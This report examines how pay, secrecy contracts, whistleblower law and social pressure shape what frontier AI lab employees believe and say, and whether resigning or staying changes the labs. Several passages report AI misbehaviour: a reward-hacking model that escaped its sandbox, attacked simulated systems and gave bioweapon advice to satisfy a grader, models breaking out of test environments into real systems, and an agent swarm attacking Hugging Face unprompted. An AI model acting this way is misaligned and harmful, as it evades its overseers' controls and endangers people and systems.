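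## How do pay, secrecy and colleagues affect what they think and say?

Even when researchers decide in advance what would make them leave a lab, pay, contracts and friendships can make it harder to recognise that moment or to explain afterwards why they left. The effects on speech are fairly well documented because some of the contracts became public. Evidence about the effects on belief comes mostly from personal testimony and research outside AI.

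### How lab pay works

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to receive them. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually including a period of service. Vesting is the schedule on which the employee gains full ownership. Technology companies commonly release a quarter of a grant after one year and the rest in instalments over the next three. Someone with a $4 million grant on those terms who quits after 18 months keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million.

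Employees have a reason to stay until their shares vest. Vested shares give them a reason to want the company to do well, even after they leave.

The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary show how large the equity portion of pay can be. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company employed an average of 110 people and paid them about £794,000 each in salary. Share awards came to another £168 million, about 65% of all staff costs. The averages include sales staff as well as researchers, and a few very large awards could have raised them.

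The sums at Anthropic are larger still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values the shares behind employees' options and stock units at $43.9 million per worker, based on the price set for the company's stock market listing in November. That is before tax and before the price employees must pay to use their options, and a typical recent recruit probably has far less. But it gives a sense of how much money a safety decision could cost the people making it. The average holding covers about 528,000 shares, so each one-dollar change in the share price changes its value by roughly half a million dollars. On the second day of trading the price fell from $97.17 to $88.91 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), which took about $4.4 million off the average holding.

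Staff who can sell their shares are freer than those who can't, because they can better afford to resign. According to the Chinese business site 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part, which excluded many newer staff.

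*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. When Anthropic let employees sell shares earlier in 2026, they sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy (金融界, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026), possibly because they expected a better price after the listing.

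### Does the money change their minds?

A stake in the outcome can change how people read evidence, even when they are trying to be accurate. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. When the students knew their side before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only afterwards, 6% failed. Knowing their side beforehand had apparently affected how they read the facts.

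Evidence about AI risk is at least as ambiguous as evidence about a road accident, and lab employees have far more money at stake. But the argument that this money biases their judgment rests on analogy, because nobody has published a study comparing their estimates of the risk with the value of their shares.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic, an employee of the company denied that their equity mattered much. The employee said they didn't notice their shares influencing them when they argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money. They added that if wealth were driving their behaviour, they would put more effort into reducing their taxes. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. That seems right, since introspection is poor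 evidence against an unconscious bias.

Carlsmith writes that the conflict of interest is real because an influential lab employee who decides in favour of safety may lose money, and the loss could be very large if the decision is to drop out of the race. He took equity in Anthropic anyway, at least for now. His reasons included donations, but also security, helping his family, and perhaps having children. He said he would try to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

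He also argued that if safety staff were asked to refuse equity and got nothing in return, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, giving researchers who care about both safety and money another reason to choose capabilities. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this problem, but capabilities staff and executives would still have their shares, and executives usually have more say over whether a model is released.

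Many employees have promised to give shares away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to Canelakes, and the company matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay said their own pledge, of half their equity, was legally binding.

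A binding pledge removes much of the personal gain but leaves a stake in the share price. For longer-serving employees, the match turns a $1 million pledge of stock into a $4 million gift, so a 10% fall in the price costs the charities $400,000. The employee acknowledged this source of bias but argued that their own shares hardly added to it, because colleagues' much larger donations to the same causes already gave them a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. This may be true, but it means that a whole group of safety-motivated people, including some who own no shares, have an altruistic reason to want the company to succeed commercially.

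### Contracts that forbade criticism

Nearly all technology companies make staff sign confidentiality agreements, which protect information such as training methods, unreleased products and customers' data. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which for many people was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said this put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk.

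OpenAI's agreements restricting what former employees could say are the clearest documented case of a lab using money to buy silence. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said publicly that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested shares. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by contract.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from those terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and told them it would not cancel their vested equity.

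Weeks later, after questions on LessWrong, the Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said Anthropic was removing the terms, would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose them. Carlsmith thinks the secret agreements were bad and that McCandlish's comment was misleading at first, though he later clarified it. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that they had signed one.

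Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and their limits can be hard to judge. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over what it called a leak. He said he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after removing sensitive details, and that colleagues often did the same. He believed his memo to the board about poor security had also contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. Whichever account is right, colleagues who saw this might well share less than the rules allow.

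### The right to warn, and the law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked labs to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk
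- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. They evidently thought that signing by name might harm them, though this doesn't show that OpenAI would have punished them.

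California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the letter. It bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to stop them from doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on what the company has done about a report.

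Its special protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That plainly includes many safety researchers, but probably not an ordinary pretraining engineer. Other laws fill some of the gap:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues able to investigate |
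| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of state or federal law | Public agencies, managers or colleagues able to investigate |
| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress or managers |
| UK whistleblowing law | Workers, such as DeepMind's in London | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or danger to health and safety | Employer or certain regulators; the press only under strict conditions |

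SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A pretraining engineer who finds the company ignoring its framework can therefore report a breach of state law and rely on the general whistleblower protection. Since Anthropic's listing, its employees can also report the company if they suspect it has lied to shareholders about safety.

The engineer is least protected when the danger seems serious but the company has broken no rule. In California, the law could protect a warning from a safety researcher but not the same warning from someone on the training team. That weakens the argument that worried people should take capabilities jobs to spot danger early, because they have less legal protection when they report it. None of the American laws in the table protects employees who take confidential information straight to the public, though such protection was the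 letter's most ambitious request.

### What current staff can say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for public writing about his own work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can write about anything else, including AI in general, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep the communications staff informally updated about this writing.

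These are generous terms for an employee of a large company, and he was content with them. But he still expected some pressures that no contract could remove. Colleagues might disapprove. Readers might scrutinise or discount his writing because of his employer, which could discourage him from raising a subject at all. He would also have confidential information to protect and less time to write. He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted, but he did not promise to speak up whenever he disagreed with the company.

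An established essayist has more bargaining power than a junior engineer, so his terms don't show what other staff could get. But labs do tolerate a good deal of alarming speech. Evan Hubinger, for example, still works at Anthropic after publicly warning about extinction. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad agreement that it could be done safely.

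Lab employees may find it easier to say that AI is dangerous than to say that their own employer is behaving badly. A critic on LessWrong argued that OpenAI's current staff voice only "permitted discontent", such as regret about the race in general, and save concrete criticism for after they leave. An OpenAI researcher disagreed and pointed to their own posts about a military contract and about the company's bad incentives on safety. The critic conceded that the posts about the contract were specific. This example disproves the claim that no current employee dares to criticize the company concretely, but it is weak evidence of how many others hold back.

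### Colleagues and friends

The most detailed sociological study of the AI safety community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer may learn about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who use that forum, and then do research that members of the same network fund and judge. A group like this can develop ideas quickly, but agreement within it is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. The study doesn't measure how far anyone changed their views to fit in.

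Studies of staff inside companies have focused more on AI ethics than on catastrophic risk. In a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for putting ethical principles into practice. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches, and found it hard to express ethical concerns in the numerical targets that managers used. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. The researchers concluded that individuals took great personal risks when they raised ethical problems. Safety staff have more standing at a lab such as Anthropic, where the founders share many of their concerns, but a pretraining engineer who wants to delay a launch could face the same obstacles.

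The Anthropic employee who played down the effect of equity thought social pressures were much stronger. The pressures they listed were their social environment, a stable high-status job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of being among the few who know what is going on. They guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, two centres of the AI world, affected a person's views at least ten times as much as owning shares. Their account deserves more weight than a denial would, because they are openly describing biases they feel themselves.

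Money and friendship are linked when colleagues all own shares in the same company, because an unwelcome argument threatens everyone's wealth as well as the mood in the office. Shared ownership can occasionally help a dissenter, though. Another commenter suggested that colleagues might listen more readily to someone who could say that slowing down would reduce the value of their own shares too.

Carlsmith had heard complaints of groupthink at Anthropic, and of overconfidence that the company would put safety ahead of commercial incentives. He couldn't assess these complaints from outside and planned to do so once he had seen the culture up close, but by then he would be part of the group he was judging. He had published his main views on AI risk before joining, which gives him some protection because he and his readers can more easily notice if those views change. He also planned to stay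 in contact with people who held other views. But he refused to promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something that justified it.

Friendships also make it awkward for people outside the labs to object to capabilities work. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum complained of constantly meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople at community events. The member believed these people were doing some of the most harmful work possible, but felt that the community's norms of charity made it rude to say so. The member wanted people to lose real status for doing capabilities work. Others replied that shunning lab staff would be a huge mistake, because the safety community is much smaller than the industry and might drive away people it needs.

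Four years later a defender of the tolerant approach wrote that the critic had been much closer to the truth, and that both of them should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research. One compromise suggested in the original discussion was to tell capabilities researchers plainly that their work seems harmful but stay friendly with them, which at least lets them hear the objection from people they respect.

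### Outsiders have pressures too

Lab staff can fairly reply that their critics aren't neutral either. A researcher who depends on grants from Coefficient Giving may hesitate to attack a theory its staff favour. Evaluators need the labs' permission to study unreleased models, which gives them a reason to word their criticism politely. Someone known on the forums for predicting disaster may be embarrassed to become more optimistic. These pressures are plausible, but the evidence for them is no better than the evidence about equity.

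These pressures can also conflict. A forum can reward pessimism while a funder with ties to a lab discourages criticism of it. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The value of the nonprofit's stake still depends on Anthropic's success.

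One commenter on Carlsmith's essay agreed that AI pessimists have social biases too, but thought it reasonable to hold people to a higher standard when they work for a company whose product might destroy the world. Lab employees do have more responsibility, because their mistakes may help to release a dangerous system, while a critic's mistakes can waste money or delay something useful. But this difference in responsibility doesn't make the critic's estimate of the risk any more accurate.

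The financial gap between insiders and outsiders may soon narrow. Pollard reports that nonprofits are preparing for large gifts from Anthropic's staff, and that some observers expect groups connected to effective altruism to gain the most. An independent safety organisation that accepts such gifts would have a reason to stay on good terms with the people it criticises, and its budget would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

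## Do they change the labs, by staying or by resigning?

Employees who think their lab is being reckless can argue for change from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "voice" and "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that managers listen to a complaint partly because the person making it might leave, but that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, and then it loses its best critics.

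Hirschman also explained why some people stay too long. When an organisation can harm everyone, people can't protect themselves by resigning, and they can always argue that things would get worse without them. He thought officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War had stayed in the US government partly for these reasons. Their superiors treated them as resident doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount.

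Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without a particular employee, so the evidence consists of cases in which staff wanted something and judgements about whether the lab would have done it anyway.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, largely by building an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

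Few safety teams have won such a concrete promise from a lab, but it was for a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab's computing power triples each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, that amount falls to under 7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three.

The team apparently never got even the fixed amount. In May 2024 Fortune magazine reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

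In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise differs from the original pledge. It covers a larger total, but "safety efforts" could include the filters and RLHF that any commercial chatbot needs, and Altman gave no breakdown.

The safety team produced some results in the ten months it existed, including a study of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one and $10 million in grants for outside researchers. But two of the most senior people at the company couldn't get chips that it had publicly promised them. A junior engineer who stays at a lab in the hope of influencing it will probably find it harder.

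### When staff forced a change

Lab employees have been most powerful when nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

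The episode makes Coxon's claim that labs fear a mass exodus more plausible, but staff campaigning for safety would struggle to repeat it. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, the board could meet the employees' demand in a day, and Altman's removal had threatened a lucrative sale of their shares. Staff who want their lab to slow down are asking colleagues to accept a financial loss, and the rivals most able to hire them are usually racing too.

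Google's staff won a narrower demand in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The petition probably worked because it opposed a single contract that Google could do without, but it couldn't hold Google to its promise once the military market became more attractive.

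### The petition of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by frontier lab staff, appeared on 28 July 2026. It warns that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technology and rules for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

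*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the first day, shows 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them (267) chose to remain anonymous, even though bosses such as Dario Amodei also signed (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

The open letter is hard to describe as staff putting pressure on management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz still considered it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many insiders were willing to back it. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking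 Machines, said one of his reasons for signing was that a shared public statement can make each signatory more confident that colleagues and rivals are worried too.

The petition's signatories asked little of the labs themselves. They requested tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, and signing did not commit them to stop training larger models. Schulman went further in his comment, saying he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

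In early September the Trump administration won unanimous G20 support for guidelines that favour lighter regulation of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. By the end of the month, however, the United States and China had begun talks on AI, and by mid-October six AI companies had signed a White House accord, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Amodei says the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

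A dialogue and a hotline are modest steps towards what the petition asked for. But officials had other reasons to act. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. The petition may have helped by showing officials that the companies wouldn't oppose such steps, but there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's decision.

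### Anthropic moves researchers out of training

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the moves began months earlier and were temporary, so they do not appear to have been a response to the petition. In early April the security team had decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and it directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers and an unstated number of researchers, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had returned by early summer.

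This case is better evidence for staying than the petition is. Employees who worked on security identified a problem and got the company to stop other work until security improved. But Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to agree, because anyone who stole its best model could use it without paying for the training. The case is weaker evidence that staff could win a pause that protected only the public.

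The same post gives an example directly relevant to capabilities jobs. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those it was using, and readmitted the faulty ones only after they were fixed.

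To find out how such loopholes affect a model, Anthropic trained a large one on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated computers and, to satisfy an automatic grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the simulated cybersecurity tests.

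An engineer who builds these environments therefore makes decisions that affect safety, even though the job is capabilities work. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A reviewer who took the danger seriously might have checked again. One worried person on a training team could more plausibly reduce risk this way than by trying to change the company's strategy.

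However, a conscientious engineer who never thinks about extinction would also want to remove the loopholes, because a model that cheats on programming tasks is a worse product. Safety-motivated staff make a difference only when the product would be good enough without the fix, or when the fix would delay a launch. Anthropic doesn't say how often either happened or who argued for the freeze.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

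People often describe the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 as a wave of protest. Five of the best-known departures had quite different explanations:

| Who left | Role at OpenAI | What they said | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo (April) | Governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
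| Ilya Sutskever (May) | Chief scientist | Was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI | Founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike (May) | Co-leader of Superalignment | Safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman (August) | Cofounder | Wanted to concentrate on alignment; praised OpenAI's support for it | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage (October) | Adviser on readiness for AGI | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish | Worked on AI policy outside the labs |

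Only Kokotajlo and Leike clearly resigned in protest. Sutskever and Schulman may have been tactful because they had friends at the company and owned shares in it, but counting them as protesters means ignoring what they said.

The clearest result was that OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the vested shares of people who wouldn't promise to stay silent, mostly because Kokotajlo refused to sign and the press reported on the contracts. OpenAI also set up a board safety committee in late May, with Altman as a member, and took him off it in September. The departures probably contributed to this, though OpenAI was also facing questions from senators and reporters.

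Neither change slowed the company's research. OpenAI had announced its GPT-4o model the day before Sutskever and Leike said they were leaving, and in September it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 16 people were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, down from about 30. If his estimate is right, the resignations improved the rules about speech, but the company lost nearly half the people who might have used those rules from inside.

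An earlier group of departures had a much bigger effect, because the people who left OpenAI founded a competitor, Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Whether founding Anthropic reduced the danger is disputed, but leaving one lab to build another is unlikely to slow AI development. The same applies to Sutskever's new company.

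### Mrinank Sharma

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team, whose work included defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons. He resigned in February 2026 and hoped to study poetry. His open resignation letter described a world in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted by The Decoder, and that he saw the same thing in himself and in society.

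Sharma's letter made no specific demand, and his exit didn't prevent Anthropic from giving up its commitment to stop unilaterally at dangerous thresholds. The company did so in the rewritten scaling policy it published about two weeks after the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as the removal of a core safety commitment. Sharma may have known that the change was coming, but he didn't cite it.

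A safety researcher's resignation also has a direct downside that a pretraining researcher's doesn't. Sharma's work was meant to stop Claude from helping with a biological attack, and somebody else had to take it over. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the lab loses some capabilities research, which someone worried about the race will probably see as a benefit.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

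Coxon, who was 27 and had worked in pretraining for three years, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had joined the lab only four months earlier, for its reputation for safety, and he gave up his unvested shares. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their stock. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post criticized OpenAI just as much, so it's hard to see how the post would have made him money.

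Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. According to the summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop such systems.

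He told Mills that this pressure also distorted people's judgement. It "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, he said, and that paranoia helped people justify pushing ahead. The July break-ins had also convinced him that the danger was becoming evident. In his post he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because AI was "happening anyway" or "call for different conditions".

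Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

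Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about where to work, perhaps partly because their jobs differed. Hubinger leads research meant to make models safe, so leaving would take him away from the problem he wants to solve, while Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable. Each could think the other chose correctly without being inconsistent.

Coxon's resignation and the replies to it were also more persuasive together than either would have been alone. Without the replies, Anthropic's defenders could have dismissed Coxon as too new to understand the company, and Hubinger might never have spoken so bluntly to an audience of millions if Coxon hadn't resigned. This illustrates Hirschman's point about exit and voice, although here one person's departure made it easier for others to speak while staying.

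### Why some people were unimpressed

A journalist who covers AI complained in Fortune (2026) that Coxon's post, by then viewed more than 150 million times, was another doomsday message that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That is a fair criticism of the post as a campaign, because Coxon made no specific demand in it, whereas the Google staff had made one in 2018. He had found a clearer cause by 19 November, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, when he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

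The writer Cal Newport doubted that such warnings deserve much trust. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation. People who hear that an employee sees a more than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone may reasonably ask why he still works there.

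Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains openly available language models, argued in 2025 that a sudden explosion of self-improvement is less likely because AI progress depends on a great deal of slow work on data and experiments. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace within a year counts against the more confident versions of this view, though a doubling is still far from an explosion. If Lambert is right, Coxon gave a sincere account of what insiders believe, but the insiders are mistaken. Hubinger's agreement can't settle whether they are mistaken, because it is evidence of what people at the labs think but only weak evidence of what AI will do.

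### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

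Amodei gave two reasons that did not involve Coxon, though the timing could suggest Coxon's influence. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

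Anthropic had also promised a statement before the resignation. In its post of 31 August, a week earlier, it said the world would benefit from coordinated pacing "as soon as possible" and that it would explain its contribution in the coming weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns just before Coxon posted, and Altman had backed pacing in July. Coxon may have affected the essay's date or urgency, and he certainly enlarged its audience, but Amodei would probably have published something similar without him.

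The political response is just as hard to attribute to the resignation. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said the day after it that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Sanders was already calling for AI regulation, and anger about jobs and electricity bills had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. President Trump had deflected questions about safety a few days earlier and talked about beating China. Coxon gave politicians who wanted stricter rules a memorable witness, but there is less sign that he changed the minds of those who didn't want them.

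Meanwhile, OpenAI continued training the model it had begun in August, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. On 30 November, Anthropic announced new measures that slowed its capabilities work. It had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before doing capabilities research with any model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

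Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related projects. Coxon had left a capabilities job like theirs. Had he stayed, he might have been doing safety work within three months. People in capabilities jobs can now argue that they are a reserve of skilled staff whom a lab can switch to safety when it matters. That argument holds only if managers do switch them, and so far they have done so for limited periods or too recently for anyone to know how long it will last.

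### How much did the delay change?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But one LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another pointed out that moving researchers requires a sacrifice that an announcement doesn't, and said OpenAI had also had to slow down that autumn because of safety problems. If so, Anthropic was giving up less than six weeks of its lead.

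A third commenter expected that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Pretraining staff would be the first to know, since they would be running the training. Having worried people on those teams is therefore an advantage whenever a lab makes a promise to slow down that outsiders can't check. But an ordinary engineer would have to take the risk, probably with weaker legal protection than a safety researcher has.

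Other critics accepted that the measures were genuine but thought they were too small. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the waiting period to a model of how AI could speed up its own development. In their model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the industry, delayed it by only about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, so on these figures his policy would provide only a fraction of the time he wanted.

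Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate that agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", so persuading rivals to copy them doesn't make up for the race Anthropic encourages. Amodei presents the delay as the company's own precaution, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it came from staff pressure.

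### Do resignations leave the least worried in charge?

Stanciuc describes the labs as trapped, because each believes that stopping would hand the frontier to "whoever is least worried about it". People often make the same argument about individual employees. Suppose 20 members of a 100-person training team are worried about catastrophe. If ten of them resign and one in ten of their replacements is worried, the number of worried members falls from 20 to 11. The team then does about as much capabilities work as before, with about half as many people inclined to object.

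Resignations by worried staff could do serious harm in a small group that controls something important, such as the people who decide whether a model has passed its safety tests. Kokotajlo's estimate suggests that OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank through such departures in 2024, although Leike and Schulman took their concerns to Anthropic rather than leaving the field. Concentrating worried people at one company helps if that company reaches superintelligence first, but makes things worse if a company they left gets there first.

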